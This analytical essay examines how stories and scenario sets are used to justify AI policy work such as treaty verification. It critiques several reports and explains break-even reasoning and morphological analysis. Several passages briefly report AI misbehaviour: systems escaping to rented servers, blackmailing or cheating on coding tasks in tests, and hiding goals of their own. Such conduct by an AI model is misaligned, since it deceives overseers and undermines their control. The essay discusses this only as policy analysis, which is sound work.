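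The war-threat story is the most useful of the three because it addresses the strongest objection to the project, that a secure American lead would make a treaty unnecessary. In this story, the United States has a secure lead, but the two countries still need an agreement because China would rather threaten war than let the United States continue. Anyone who thinks that export controls and good security make treaties unnecessary has to explain why China would not make such a threat, or why the United States could ignore it.

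### Four claims a story may serve

A researcher who uses a story to justify some work may be claiming that the work could matter, that it is necessary, that it is better than the alternatives, or that it would be useful across many futures. These claims need different kinds of support.

To show that work could matter, a writer needs only one coherent story in which it does. A critic can answer by finding a step that could not happen. Scher and Thiergart mostly limit themselves to this claim, and their stories are good enough to support it, but that does not show that any of the stories is probable. *Plausibility vs. probability, prior distributions, and the garden of forking paths* (2016), a post on a statistics blog, makes this point about hypotheses in psychology. People might walk more slowly after something reminds them of the elderly, or those who like the elderly might slow down while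 those who dislike them speed up. Each idea is plausible, but there are so many others like them that each is also improbable. Similarly, it would be just as easy to write an ending to Scher and Thiergart's story in which the two governments blame each other after the attack and race to build better defences.

Showing that research is *necessary* requires comparing the same future with and without it. In the attack story, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres and counting chips, without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart find that such access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Research before the attack is necessary only for technology that takes a long time to develop and does what inspectors can't do or governments won't let them do. One example is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and reports the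 chip's location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce in quantity and fit to existing chips. The attack story would better support the claim that earlier research is necessary if the two governments had, say, six months to reach a deal before one of them gave up on it, because without a deadline they could do the research after the attack.

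To show that the work is better than the alternatives, a writer has to estimate what the alternatives would achieve. The writer can do part of this by asking what else would have helped in the same story. In the attack story, better security at one laboratory might have prevented the escape, the deaths and perhaps the need for a treaty, so a reader could reasonably prefer to fund computer security instead.

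The last claim holds only if the work is useful in futures that the writer did not pick, and analysts have several rules for comparing work across futures. Scher and Thiergart's best support for this claim is the work's overlap with domestic regulation, which they don't need a story to establish. Because of that overlap, the research would keep some, but not all, of its value if no treaty ever came.

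### Is an international regime inevitable?

At the end of the superintelligence story, Scher and Thiergart claim more than that their work could matter. They write that some version of an international regime to prevent dangerous AI activities "seems inevitable" if humanity develops powerful AI and avoids catastrophe. If so, everyone who hopes for a good outcome should expect such a regime, whatever else they believe about the future.

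Whether this is right depends on how likely humanity is to survive without a regime. Suppose that a regime has a 20 percent chance of coming about, and that humanity survives powerful AI 90 percent of the time with a regime and 60 percent of the time without one. Out of a hundred futures, humanity survives in 18 with a regime and in 48 without one. Only about 27 percent of the futures in which humanity survives contain a regime, even though a regime greatly improves the odds of survival. For 95 percent of them to contain one, the chance of surviving without a regime would have to be about 1 percent. So "inevitable" fits only if one already thinks humanity is almost certain to die without a regime.

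Many people don't think survival requires an international regime. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appear. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, but their argument does describe a way to survive without such a regime. Scher and Thiergart's own case of a secure American lead is another, at least for a while.

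The claim is more likely to be true if "some version" of a regime is defined broadly, and Scher and Thiergart allow that it could be very different from anything they discuss. If one superintelligent system that polices the whole world counts as a regime, then most surviving futures may well contain one. But such a regime gives little reason to study how inspectors should count chips in 2024.

Even a truly inevitable regime would not make early research valuable. Elsewhere in the report, Scher and Thiergart call it "likely futile" to design verification methods now that would hold up against superintelligent AI. This doesn't flatly contradict the superintelligence story, where the AI helps the inspectors and invents the methods itself, but it leaves less for today's researchers to contribute, mainly a head start on slow engineering and on winning political support. That head start matters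 in the story only because the writers chose to make it matter.

### Break-even probability

Suppose a research project costs 2 units, and its results are worth 100 if a treaty comes and nothing if it doesn't. The project is worth doing if the treaty has at least a 2 percent chance, because 2 percent of 100 is 2. That 2 percent is the project's *break-even probability*, the lowest probability of a future at which preparing for it is worth the cost. An unlikely future can easily have more than a 2 percent chance, so the common objection that a future is unlikely is not enough to rule out preparing for it.

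The treaty research is harder to justify when the money has other uses. If the same effort would produce results worth 10 on another project, the treaty research must also be worth at least 10, so the treaty needs at least a 10 percent chance. The cost is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A treaty with a 5 percent chance would justify the research if the alternative were to do nothing, but not if it were the other project.

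Suppose that a writer has five stories that lead to a treaty, each with a 3 percent chance. The research is worth 3 on the strength of any one of them, well short of 10. But if no two of the stories can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 15 percent, and the research is worth 15. A critic who correctly found each story too unlikely on its own would reject a project that deserved the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart worked, complains about a similar mistake in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. He notes that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing everything that has to go right on one route and leaving out the other routes.

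Adding the stories' probabilities is correct only if the stories don't overlap. Scher and Thiergart's stories do overlap, since a treaty after an attack in the late 2020s could be followed by a superintelligence that sets up monitoring in the 2030s. A writer can avoid the problem by sorting futures by a single feature, such as what first brings the two governments to negotiate. An accident, a threat of war and a change of government would then count as separate routes, each covering many possible stories.

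The research also has to be worth the full 100 in all five stories. If it is worth 100 in two of them and only 40 in the other three, its expected value falls to 9.6, and the other project is slightly better. The war-threat story could easily be one of the weaker ones, because nearly all the inspections would take place in the United States, so methods for finding hidden chips in China would matter much less.

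The payoff should measure the difference the research makes. If another team would produce the same results half the time, the research is worth 50 on average, and the required chance of a treaty rises to 20 percent. But the research may also make a treaty more likely, as Scher and Thiergart hope, since good verification has helped bring about agreements in the past. Suppose the chance of a treaty is 9 percent without the research and 10 percent with it, and a well-verified treaty is worth 500 more than no treaty. The research is then worth 9 for improving treaties that would have come anyway, plus 5 for the extra chance of getting one. The total of 14 is enough to justify the research, but 9 alone would not be.

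Some writers make the stakes so high that almost any probability is enough for their argument. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Reflective Altruism, a blog that criticises such reasoning, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". It quotes one writer who argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Another starts from an estimate of 10^52 happy future people, gives it a 0.01 percent chance of being right, and concludes that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would create 10^28 extra lives.

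With a payoff like that, the calculation justifies research based on any story, so it no longer helps anyone choose. High stakes may be a reason to work on AI, but they don't settle which AI problem to work on. They matter less when both options protect the same future. If verification research would lower the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, and alignment research at the same cost would lower it by 0.002, alignment research would do twice as much good, however many people might live in the future.

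### Reasoning from convenient assumptions

In a mostly serious essay published on April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky argued that humanity would very probably fail to align superintelligent AI. He warned that people who believe every realistic plan will fail may assume something hopeful, such as that alignment will turn out to be easy, because their work would be useless otherwise. When they meet another problem, they make another hopeful assumption, and after a few of these they are planning carefully for a world that almost certainly won't exist. He advised people to keep thinking about the world as it is and to value any small improvement in the odds of success, an attitude he called dying with dignity.

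Jeffrey Ladish replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. "Play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one of them will come up. Trying to limit the damage instead usually just means losing more slowly. Ladish thinks Yudkowsky also recommends playing to your outs, under a more depressing name. To guard against wishful thinking, Ladish separates "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, so a person can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others will.

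Suppose that humanity is doomed in 50 percent of futures and safe in 40 percent, whatever a researcher does. The researcher's work can only make a difference in the other 10 percent, so it makes sense to choose the work that would help most there. But the researcher should not start to believe those futures are likely, and a funder should still count them at 10 percent.

Several readers objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways AI might go well. This matters most for drastic plans. Suppose a plan raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in the 10 percent of futures that could go either way, but lowers it by 10 points in the 40 percent that would have been safe. The plan lowers the overall chance of survival by 2 points, because it adds 2 and subtracts 4, but a person who has stopped thinking about the safe futures will see only the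 gain.

Scher and Thiergart assume very strong political will among the great powers, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. This is a legitimate way to choose a topic, because a treaty requires strong political will, among other things, and without a treaty there will be nothing to verify.

But the assumption also affects their findings. They conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, largely because willing governments would let inspectors into their data centres. Less willing governments might refuse, and the technical methods that require less access are mostly years away. An official who reads only that verification is "likely feasible" could wrongly conclude that a reluctant government would be nearly as easy to check. Scher and Thiergart do state the condition, but a story about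 a half-hearted treaty would have shown how much their conclusion depends on it.

The number of assumptions matters too. One reader of Ladish's essay recalled Yudkowsky saying that people can get away with this kind of assumption about once. The full range of methods in the verification report can work only if governments want a treaty, there is time to develop the technology, advanced chips still come from a small number of factories, and nobody has a superintelligent system that helps them cheat. If each condition had an independent 50 percent chance of holding, all four would hold about 6 percent of the time. That would be above the 2 percent bar in the earlier example but below the 10 percent one.

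### Are stories evidence?

Some critics think stories should carry no weight at all. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay by a Finnish writer who has reviewed papers for computer science conferences, argues that a narrative is never evidence, because someone can always write another with a different ending. Adding a model doesn't necessarily help. The writer cites a local saying that a skilled Excel user can justify any decision. When the city council debates a railway, supporters and opponents of the project each adjust the expected number of passengers until the forecast suits them. The essay's main example is *AI 2027*, but the same criticism applies to the attack story, which could just as plausibly end with the two governments racing.

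The essay is right that writing a story does not make its events more likely. But a story can refute a claim that something is impossible or unnecessary, because one coherent counterexample is enough, even an unlikely one. The war-threat story, for example, refutes the claim that a secure lead removes the need for agreements.

Readers of the essay replied that doing nothing is also a decision made without good evidence. The writer answered that the real alternative is to spend the money on something with proven benefits. One reader then pointed out that strong evidence for one project doesn't prove that it is better than another whose value is uncertain, but accepted that people should be suspicious of uncertain estimates and shrink them. Shrinking an estimate takes account of the weak evidence without treating the project as worthless. For example, if a speculative project seems to be worth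 15 but similar projects are usually worth about 4, a cautious funder might average the two and value it at 9.5. A proven project worth 10 would then win by a small margin.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. AI companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good safety record may reveal little about rare disasters, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

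Casper and colleagues also show how industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil fuel interests later made much the same argument about climate change. These examples are powerful, but in both cases the people giving the warning were right. A fairer test of whether to act early would also count warnings that proved false.

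Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because many of these produce evidence. For example, if a government makes companies register any model that costs more than a certain amount to train, officials will learn who is building what, even if the amount is badly set and some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

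The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, whose call for evidence-based policy Casper and colleagues criticise, demand a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. The Finnish essayist supports preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of Finland's general emergency preparations, since this costs little and could help greatly in a crisis. Most of them could therefore accept a story as grounds for cheap, reversible work, such as research on verification. A binding limit on training runs is a bigger commitment, and the attack story alone would be a poor reason to adopt one.

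A story can also help people decide where to look for evidence. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, which led people to check. Someone who takes the attack story seriously could likewise test whether current AI systems can copy themselves to rented servers, and how quickly a cloud company would notice.

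### Stories that support a ban or faster adoption

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a story to help justify a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, a much more drastic step than research. The story, about a fictional AI called Sable, is one of the book's three parts. It can show one way humanity might go extinct, but the book's title is a claim about every attempt to build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and no single story can establish that. Scher and Thiergart need only one plausible future in which their work is useful, so a story suits their purpose much better.

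A ban could be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction were well below 100 percent. Its supporters would then have to estimate that chance, how much a ban would lower it, and what people would lose by going without the technology. They would also have to show that less drastic measures would fail.

Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute that last step. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers get only one try, because they can correct an AI's faults only before it is powerful enough to kill everyone. Methods tested on weak systems therefore have to work the first time on a strong one. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems will instead pass through a long middle stage in which people can still find and fix problems. They compare this stage to the position of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world. They add that OpenAI's models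 became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through repeated corrections.

That record is good evidence that developers can improve systems that are too weak to resist them. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept this, so it doesn't settle what happens later. Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument when they ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about today's systems, since this doesn't require proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. The book's online appendix offers some evidence about current systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien motives in this behaviour, whereas Barnett and colleagues call it distinctly human. Researchers might be able to decide between these interpretations by writing down a prediction on which the two theories disagree and then testing it,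 but a new chapter about Sable would not help.

MIRI had adopted a similar goal before either the book or the verification report appeared. In May 2024, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the institute aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Scher and Thiergart, who published their report that November, stress that its views are their own, but a reader may fairly suspect that the interest in international agreements came first and the stories afterwards. Stories written in that order can still be good, but readers have reason to check whether the writers also told the story that suits them least. Scher and Thiergart mention the future in which a secure American lead makes a treaty unnecessary, but they didn't write it out as a fourth story.

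*Europe 2031*, a scenario published in 2026, supports a very different policy, faster adoption of AI. To justify that policy, a writer has to show that delay would cause the harm in the story and that adopting AI sooner would prevent it. Predicting rapid progress in AI is not enough, since Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to become extremely powerful but draw the opposite conclusion.

### Past agreements as an alternative to stories

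Researchers can also use history to defend a focus on international verification. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. These covered nuclear energy, American and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and the export of sensitive goods.

The contrast between the chemical and biological weapons treaties is the most instructive. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation that can send inspectors to any member state. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections and relies on governments to share information voluntarily. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it, and the outside world found out from defectors. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any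 international agreement on AI. The cases are few, and the weapons differ in more than their treaties, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment would be. But it supports the decision to concentrate on verification, which none of Scher and Thiergart's stories could do.

The same history makes it look riskier to leave out enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites but must leave punishment to the UN Security Council and member states. Syria used chemical weapons despite the inspectors, and lost some of its rights under the convention. Russia stopped allowing inspections of its nuclear arsenal in 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. It said it would keep to the limits on warheads, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. A writer could base the scenario missing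 from the verification report on this history, with a half-hearted treaty under which inspections work well for ten years and then stop because of a war unrelated to AI.

Stories can also address questions that history leaves open. None of the five agreements dealt with a technology that might speed up its own development, so researchers can't learn from them how inspectors would cope with one that changes every few months. Researchers also can't learn how likely rivals are to reach an agreement, because all five cases ended in one. To estimate that likelihood, they would also have to count the arms races that ended without an agreement.

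## Building a set of possible futures

In all three futures that Scher and Thiergart wrote, a treaty on AI training would be useful. Planners who want a fairer set usually start by identifying the factors that could make futures differ, then work out how those factors could combine, and then choose which combinations to turn into stories. The choice still takes judgement, but readers can see which combinations the planners left out.

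The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, has built two sets of AI scenarios this way. It produced the first in a hurry in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science explained its method in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the government published in April 2025.

### From 27 factors to five futures

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the first set. The team listed 27 uncertain factors, including chip shortages, public opinion of AI and the level of global conflict. Experts thought some developments were fairly certain, such as further improvement in frontier models over the next few years, so the team left these off the list and assumed them in every scenario. A factor helps to tell futures apart only if it matters greatly and could plausibly go more than one way. Planners call such factors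 critical uncertainties.

The 27 factors would give more than 134 million combinations even if each had only two outcomes, so the team grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

GO-Science then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of the five factors. For capability, one outcome was AI that improves gradually and only responds to requests, with a human watching. The other was an early form of AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals. GO-Science admitted that two outcomes per factor were unrealistically few, but using only two kept the number of combinations to 32 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

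The team then compared each pair of outcomes and discarded combinations that seemed incoherent or especially implausible, which left 13 combinations. Experts voted to help pick the five most diverse and interesting. After this selection, the team put the detail back, scored each future from 1 to 5 on each factor, and wrote a narrative of how the world might get there by 2030. The five were "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI Disappoints".

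The two futures with the most open access to AI score 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with the most tightly controlled access score 4 or 5. This pattern is easy to miss in the stories. An official who tests a policy on open models against this set will see such models only in unsafe futures, and may conclude that openness causes the danger, even though the team and its experts chose to pair the two. No future scores above 3 for global cooperation, so anyone studying a treaty would find no future in which countries seem ready to sign one. Comparing the scores before writing the narratives takes a few minutes and would reveal both problems.

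### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, GO-Science worked with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department to publish a new set of scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It kept the method but adjusted the factors after comments from reviewers. The first set had treated AI use and its effect on jobs as one factor. The new set separates them, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The new set therefore has six factors, which give 64 combinations if each has two outcomes.

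Each factor now has a five-point scale that runs between the most extreme outcomes that seem plausible for 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026, and a 5 for security still includes some malicious use. The five futures follow three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Future | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
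|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI causes less disruption than people expected. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but humans stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, companies use similar AI to replace staff, and British unemployment rises to recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, and the leading system hides goals of its own.

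Giving two futures the same capability lets a department see how much depends on things other than the speed of AI progress. The new set also fills both gaps in the first. Take-Off combines restricted access with poor security, and Augmented Growth has strong cooperation. In Augmented Growth, allied governments share safety standards but struggle to confirm that other countries comply, and increasingly suspect some of cheating. This scenario supports research on verification better than anything in the first set, and its writers were not arguing for that research.

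The set also has no future that combines the highest capability with strong cooperation, so researchers cannot use it to examine a treaty that holds while AI advances rapidly. GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely used. The set therefore has no future in which AI is extremely capable but laws or public distrust keep most organisations from using it.

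### Morphological analysis on a small grid

To discard combinations, GO-Science used general morphological analysis, a method that Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, traces to Fritz Zwicky. Ritchey (2022) sets out the steps in a later overview with the same main title. The analyst lists the factors, gives each a few possible values, and then compares the values two at a time, asking whether both could be true in the same world. A ministry considering a treaty on AI training might start with this grid:

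| American lead over China | Chips needed to train a frontier model | Governments that want a limit |
|---|---|---|
| More than a year | Hundreds of thousands | Both |
| Less than a year | About 5,000 | One or neither |
| None, because China leads | | |

Each future takes one value from each column, so there are twelve (3 × 2 × 2). An analyst might decide that a lead of more than a year cannot be combined with training on 5,000 chips, because China would soon catch up if training needed so few chips. That removes two futures. The analyst might also decide that a country with such a lead would never want a limit. That rules out two futures, one of which was already removed, so nine remain.

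In Scher and Thiergart's war-threat story, the United States has a secure lead but accepts a limit because China threatens war. Leaving this scenario out would make research on verification look less useful than it is. The set should also include a future in which an American company has a secret algorithm that lets it train its models on very few chips, while nobody else can. Counting chips would achieve little in that case, so leaving it out would make verification research look more useful than it is.

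Ritchey allows three grounds for rejecting a pair. It may be a contradiction in terms, like a monopoly with five equal rivals. It may be very implausible in practice, which is what the analyst claimed in both cases above. Or the analysts may exclude it because of their own values or priorities, but only if they do so carefully and label the exclusion clearly. Ritchey also advises them to stay open to combinations that seem impossible or weird at first.

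Comparing pairs saves no work in a grid this small, which has sixteen pairs and only twelve futures, but it does in larger grids. Seven factors with six values each produce 279,936 futures but only 756 pairs, and rejecting one pair eliminates 7,776 futures. Ritchey says that a typical grid shrinks by 90 or even 99 percent. This reduction makes the method practical, but one careless judgement can remove thousands of futures that nobody has looked at.

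### When there are too many combinations

Two factors with three values each give nine futures, which a person can consider one by one. In an example from Convergence Analysis, the two factors are when AGI arrives and how difficult it is to make AI safe. Convergence Analysis thinks this approach usually becomes unmanageable at around four to six factors.

Hua and Belfield (2023) reached that limit in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, which examines whether European competition law could still restrain AI developers as the technology advanced. Four of their factors had three values and one had six, which makes 486 combinations, so they examined one factor at a time.

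They had published a shorter version of the argument on Verfassungsblog (2022), a site about law, under nearly the same title. They argue that, all else being equal, enforcement works less well when AI develops quickly, because a fine that arrives years later does not bring back competitors that have left the market. Enforcement works better if the main bottleneck is computing power rather than data or talent, because regulators can measure computing power and could more easily make a company transfer some of it.

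Examining factors separately hides how they interact. Hua and Belfield find that a monopolist may be easier to prosecute because its market power is easier to prove, and that a developer linked to a state may be harder to prosecute because it may claim immunity. If a monopolist is linked to a state and its immunity claim succeeds, the court has no jurisdiction, and proof of market power doesn't help the prosecution. Convergence Analysis makes the same point about its grid. People might generally prefer AGI to arrive later, but if making it safe turns out to be easy, they might prefer it sooner.

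In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used 14 factors with 47 values between them, which gives 15,116,544 combinations, too many to examine one by one. They surveyed experts in the public and private sectors about likelihood and impact, then used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. They called these "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

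This keeps the interactions between factors, but as Convergence Analysis points out, the four scenarios are only as reliable as the expert forecasts behind them. A future that none of the experts expects will not show up as a cluster, so the method is better for organising what experts already think than for finding what they have missed.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with 25 factors and cut them to nine before combining them, dropping those that were mainly causes or consequences of others. It left out job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on how autonomously AI can work. In 2026, GO-Science instead made job losses a separate factor. That makes sense for a government that has to pay unemployment benefits, even though job losses and AI autonomy are less independent than is ideal for scenario planning.

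CFG's nine factors are yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations of answers. The questions have definite thresholds. For example, the answer for automated AI research is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The team removed combinations containing implausible or irrelevant pairs or triplets of answers and grouped the rest into about ten types.

CFG published examples of the futures it rejected, with reasons, so readers can check them. It ruled out any future without a treaty in which one developer leads its competitors by at least a year and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Both conditions can hold, despite seeming contradictory, if a Chinese developer leads by a year, because the leading American developer is then behind, which counts as less than a year ahead. Read literally, the rule excludes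 a future that Western governments would want to consider.

The finished set, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. In Plateau, the leading company gambles on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the results are disappointing and AI becomes a cheap everyday tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, outsiders remove that model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking begins. Because both endings share a beginning, readers can see which events lead to each one.

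### Whether to write policy into the scenarios

GO-Science leaves new British government policy out of both its sets of scenarios. A scenario in which regulation has already solved the problem can't show whether regulation would work. Leaving new policy out also lets departments with different proposals test them against the same futures.

Assuming that the government takes no action makes the futures less realistic and often gloomier. GO-Science made this assumption, but called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would need government action, so the team deliberately included no largely favourable future in the first set. As a result, a proposal to leave AI alone could not do well in any of them. The 2026 edition added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

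Other governments do act in these scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government. It is hard to keep British policy out entirely when cooperation is one of the factors. The shared safety standards in Augmented Growth come from allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, so that scenario includes a British decision.

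CFG includes policy in its scenarios. One of its nine questions is whether at least twenty countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI. Readers can then think about life under a treaty and how it might fail, but they can't measure what the treaty achieves, because other things change too. For example, in both endings of Diplomacy, a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training runs, and a reader could easily credit diplomacy for the slowdown instead. Some researchers go further than CFG and define each scenario by how governments respond to AI.

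A sensible rule is to leave open the decisions that the reader can make and specify those that other people make. Convergence Analysis notes that one actor may be able to change a condition that is fixed for another. For example, scenarios written for a British minister should specify whether the United States and China sign a treaty, since that is mostly an outside event, but scenarios written for the White House should leave it open because it is a choice for the president.

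Another option is to finish the story first and introduce the policy afterwards. In their survey on generative AI and the news, Kieslich and colleagues waited until people had written their stories, then asked whether a rule requiring clear labels on AI-generated content would change what happened. Forty-three respondents expected the rule to be highly effective, 23 partly effective and 23 not effective at all. Some doubters pointed out that people who spread fake news on purpose would ignore the rule. These answers are opinions and don't test the rule, but the rule could not influence the stories because the question came last.

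### Whether to give likelihoods

GO-Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 report. CFG considered including them but decided against it, because it wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead there. Percentages that add up to 100 would also have no clear meaning for GO-Science's five futures, because the futures overlap and the world could move from one into another.

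Scenario reports still include judgements about likelihood. One of CFG's main conclusions is that non-disruptive scenarios are "unlikely". GO-Science expects frontier development to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, which makes Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier, seem unlikely. Rough explicit estimates would be more useful to readers than these hints.

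Users make such judgements too. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that highly capable AI would exist and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Dropping the slower futures lost material useful for planning, whether or not those futures are still plausible. In Open Frontier, for example, frequent cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure even though AI progress has slowed, and hospitals need to be ready for such attacks.

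One solution is to estimate which of the three trajectories will match events best, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Another is to ask for forecasts conditional on each scenario. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely different levels of harm would be over five years under each of two scenarios. A ministry can use such forecasts to see which scenario is more dangerous, and in what way, even if nobody agrees on which is coming.

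### Who should write them

A small team can produce a consistent story quickly, but its members may share the same blind spots. CFG's staff wrote the drafts and then asked 20 outside experts to criticise them. The staff had assumed an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff was more likely if governments acted cautiously, so CFG wrote both endings.

CFG deliberately chose experts with no direct ties to industry, whereas GO-Science took advice from people at AI companies, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Company researchers often know the most about what AI will soon be able to do, but their employers also have a lot to gain from how governments see the future. It seems reasonable to consult them about capabilities and let other people decide which futures to keep.

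Expert panels are also less independent of one another than they look. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs contributed to both CFG's scenarios and GO-Science's 2026 set. CFG's experts also included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*. If these sets agree that AI may soon automate its own research, that is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never spoken.

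Researchers can also collect scenarios from many people outside the field. Kieslich and colleagues collected 156 stories, 52 each from news consumers, technology developers and content creators such as journalists and copywriters. They removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that AI might have written, and found 50 specific harms in the remaining 119. Many came from the writers' own working lives. Content creators described newsrooms where publishing first mattered more than being accurate, and participants from Poland linked disinformation to Russia's war against Ukraine. Kieslich and colleagues think earlier expert lists paid less attention to the economic pressures on media workers.

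None of the 119 stories mentioned the environmental costs of AI, which experts often list, perhaps partly because the instructions focused on the news. Some of the remedies would also run into legal trouble. For example, a complete ban on generative AI could conflict with freedom of expression. Kieslich and colleagues therefore want experts or other members of the public to evaluate such stories before anyone bases policy on them. Lay authors are probably most useful early on, while planners are still listing factors. For a treaty on AI training, the best people to ask might be customs officers, data-centre technicians and retired weapons inspectors, who know how people cheat in practice.

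### Faults to look for

Some sets of scenarios describe the same future more than once, changing only the tone. A simple check is to ignore the adjectives and ask whether a reader would act differently in each future. The answer can depend on the reader. GO-Science scores job displacement at 4 in Transformation Economy and 5 in Take-Off, but describes the two labour markets in almost the same words. In both, only half of the people AI replaces find new work, and entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors. A ministry testing a retraining scheme would therefore learn little by using both scenarios, but a finance ministry would learn much more, because economic growth suffers in one and is rapid in the other.

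A set of scenarios can also mislead if the middle one is comfortable, because people shown a slow future, a fast one and one in between often treat the middle one as the forecast. Augmented Growth, the third of GO-Science's five scenarios, has middling AI capability, an economic boom and top scores for both security and cooperation. An official could plan for it and feel cautious, even though it requires several things to go well at once. GO-Science reduces this risk by including Transformation Economy, in which equally capable AI is much worse for British workers.

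Missing futures are harder to notice, and those in which the writer's favoured policy is useless matter most. CFG left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. It was open about this, as Ritchey would want. But if a legislator tests a ban on releasing such models against the remaining combinations, the ban will look better than it should, because every remaining future with powerful open models also includes large-scale misuse.

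Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, a paper from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, outlines a way to map the entire range of outcomes on a subject, which makes gaps easier to see. Writers with less time can check the combinations they rejected for any in which their preferred policy would fail or make no difference. For research on verification, these include a future in which the United States keeps a secure lead and China does not threaten war, and one in which training needs so few chips that inspectors cannot find them. If the final set has no such future, writers should add one, even if the experts voted for something more interesting.

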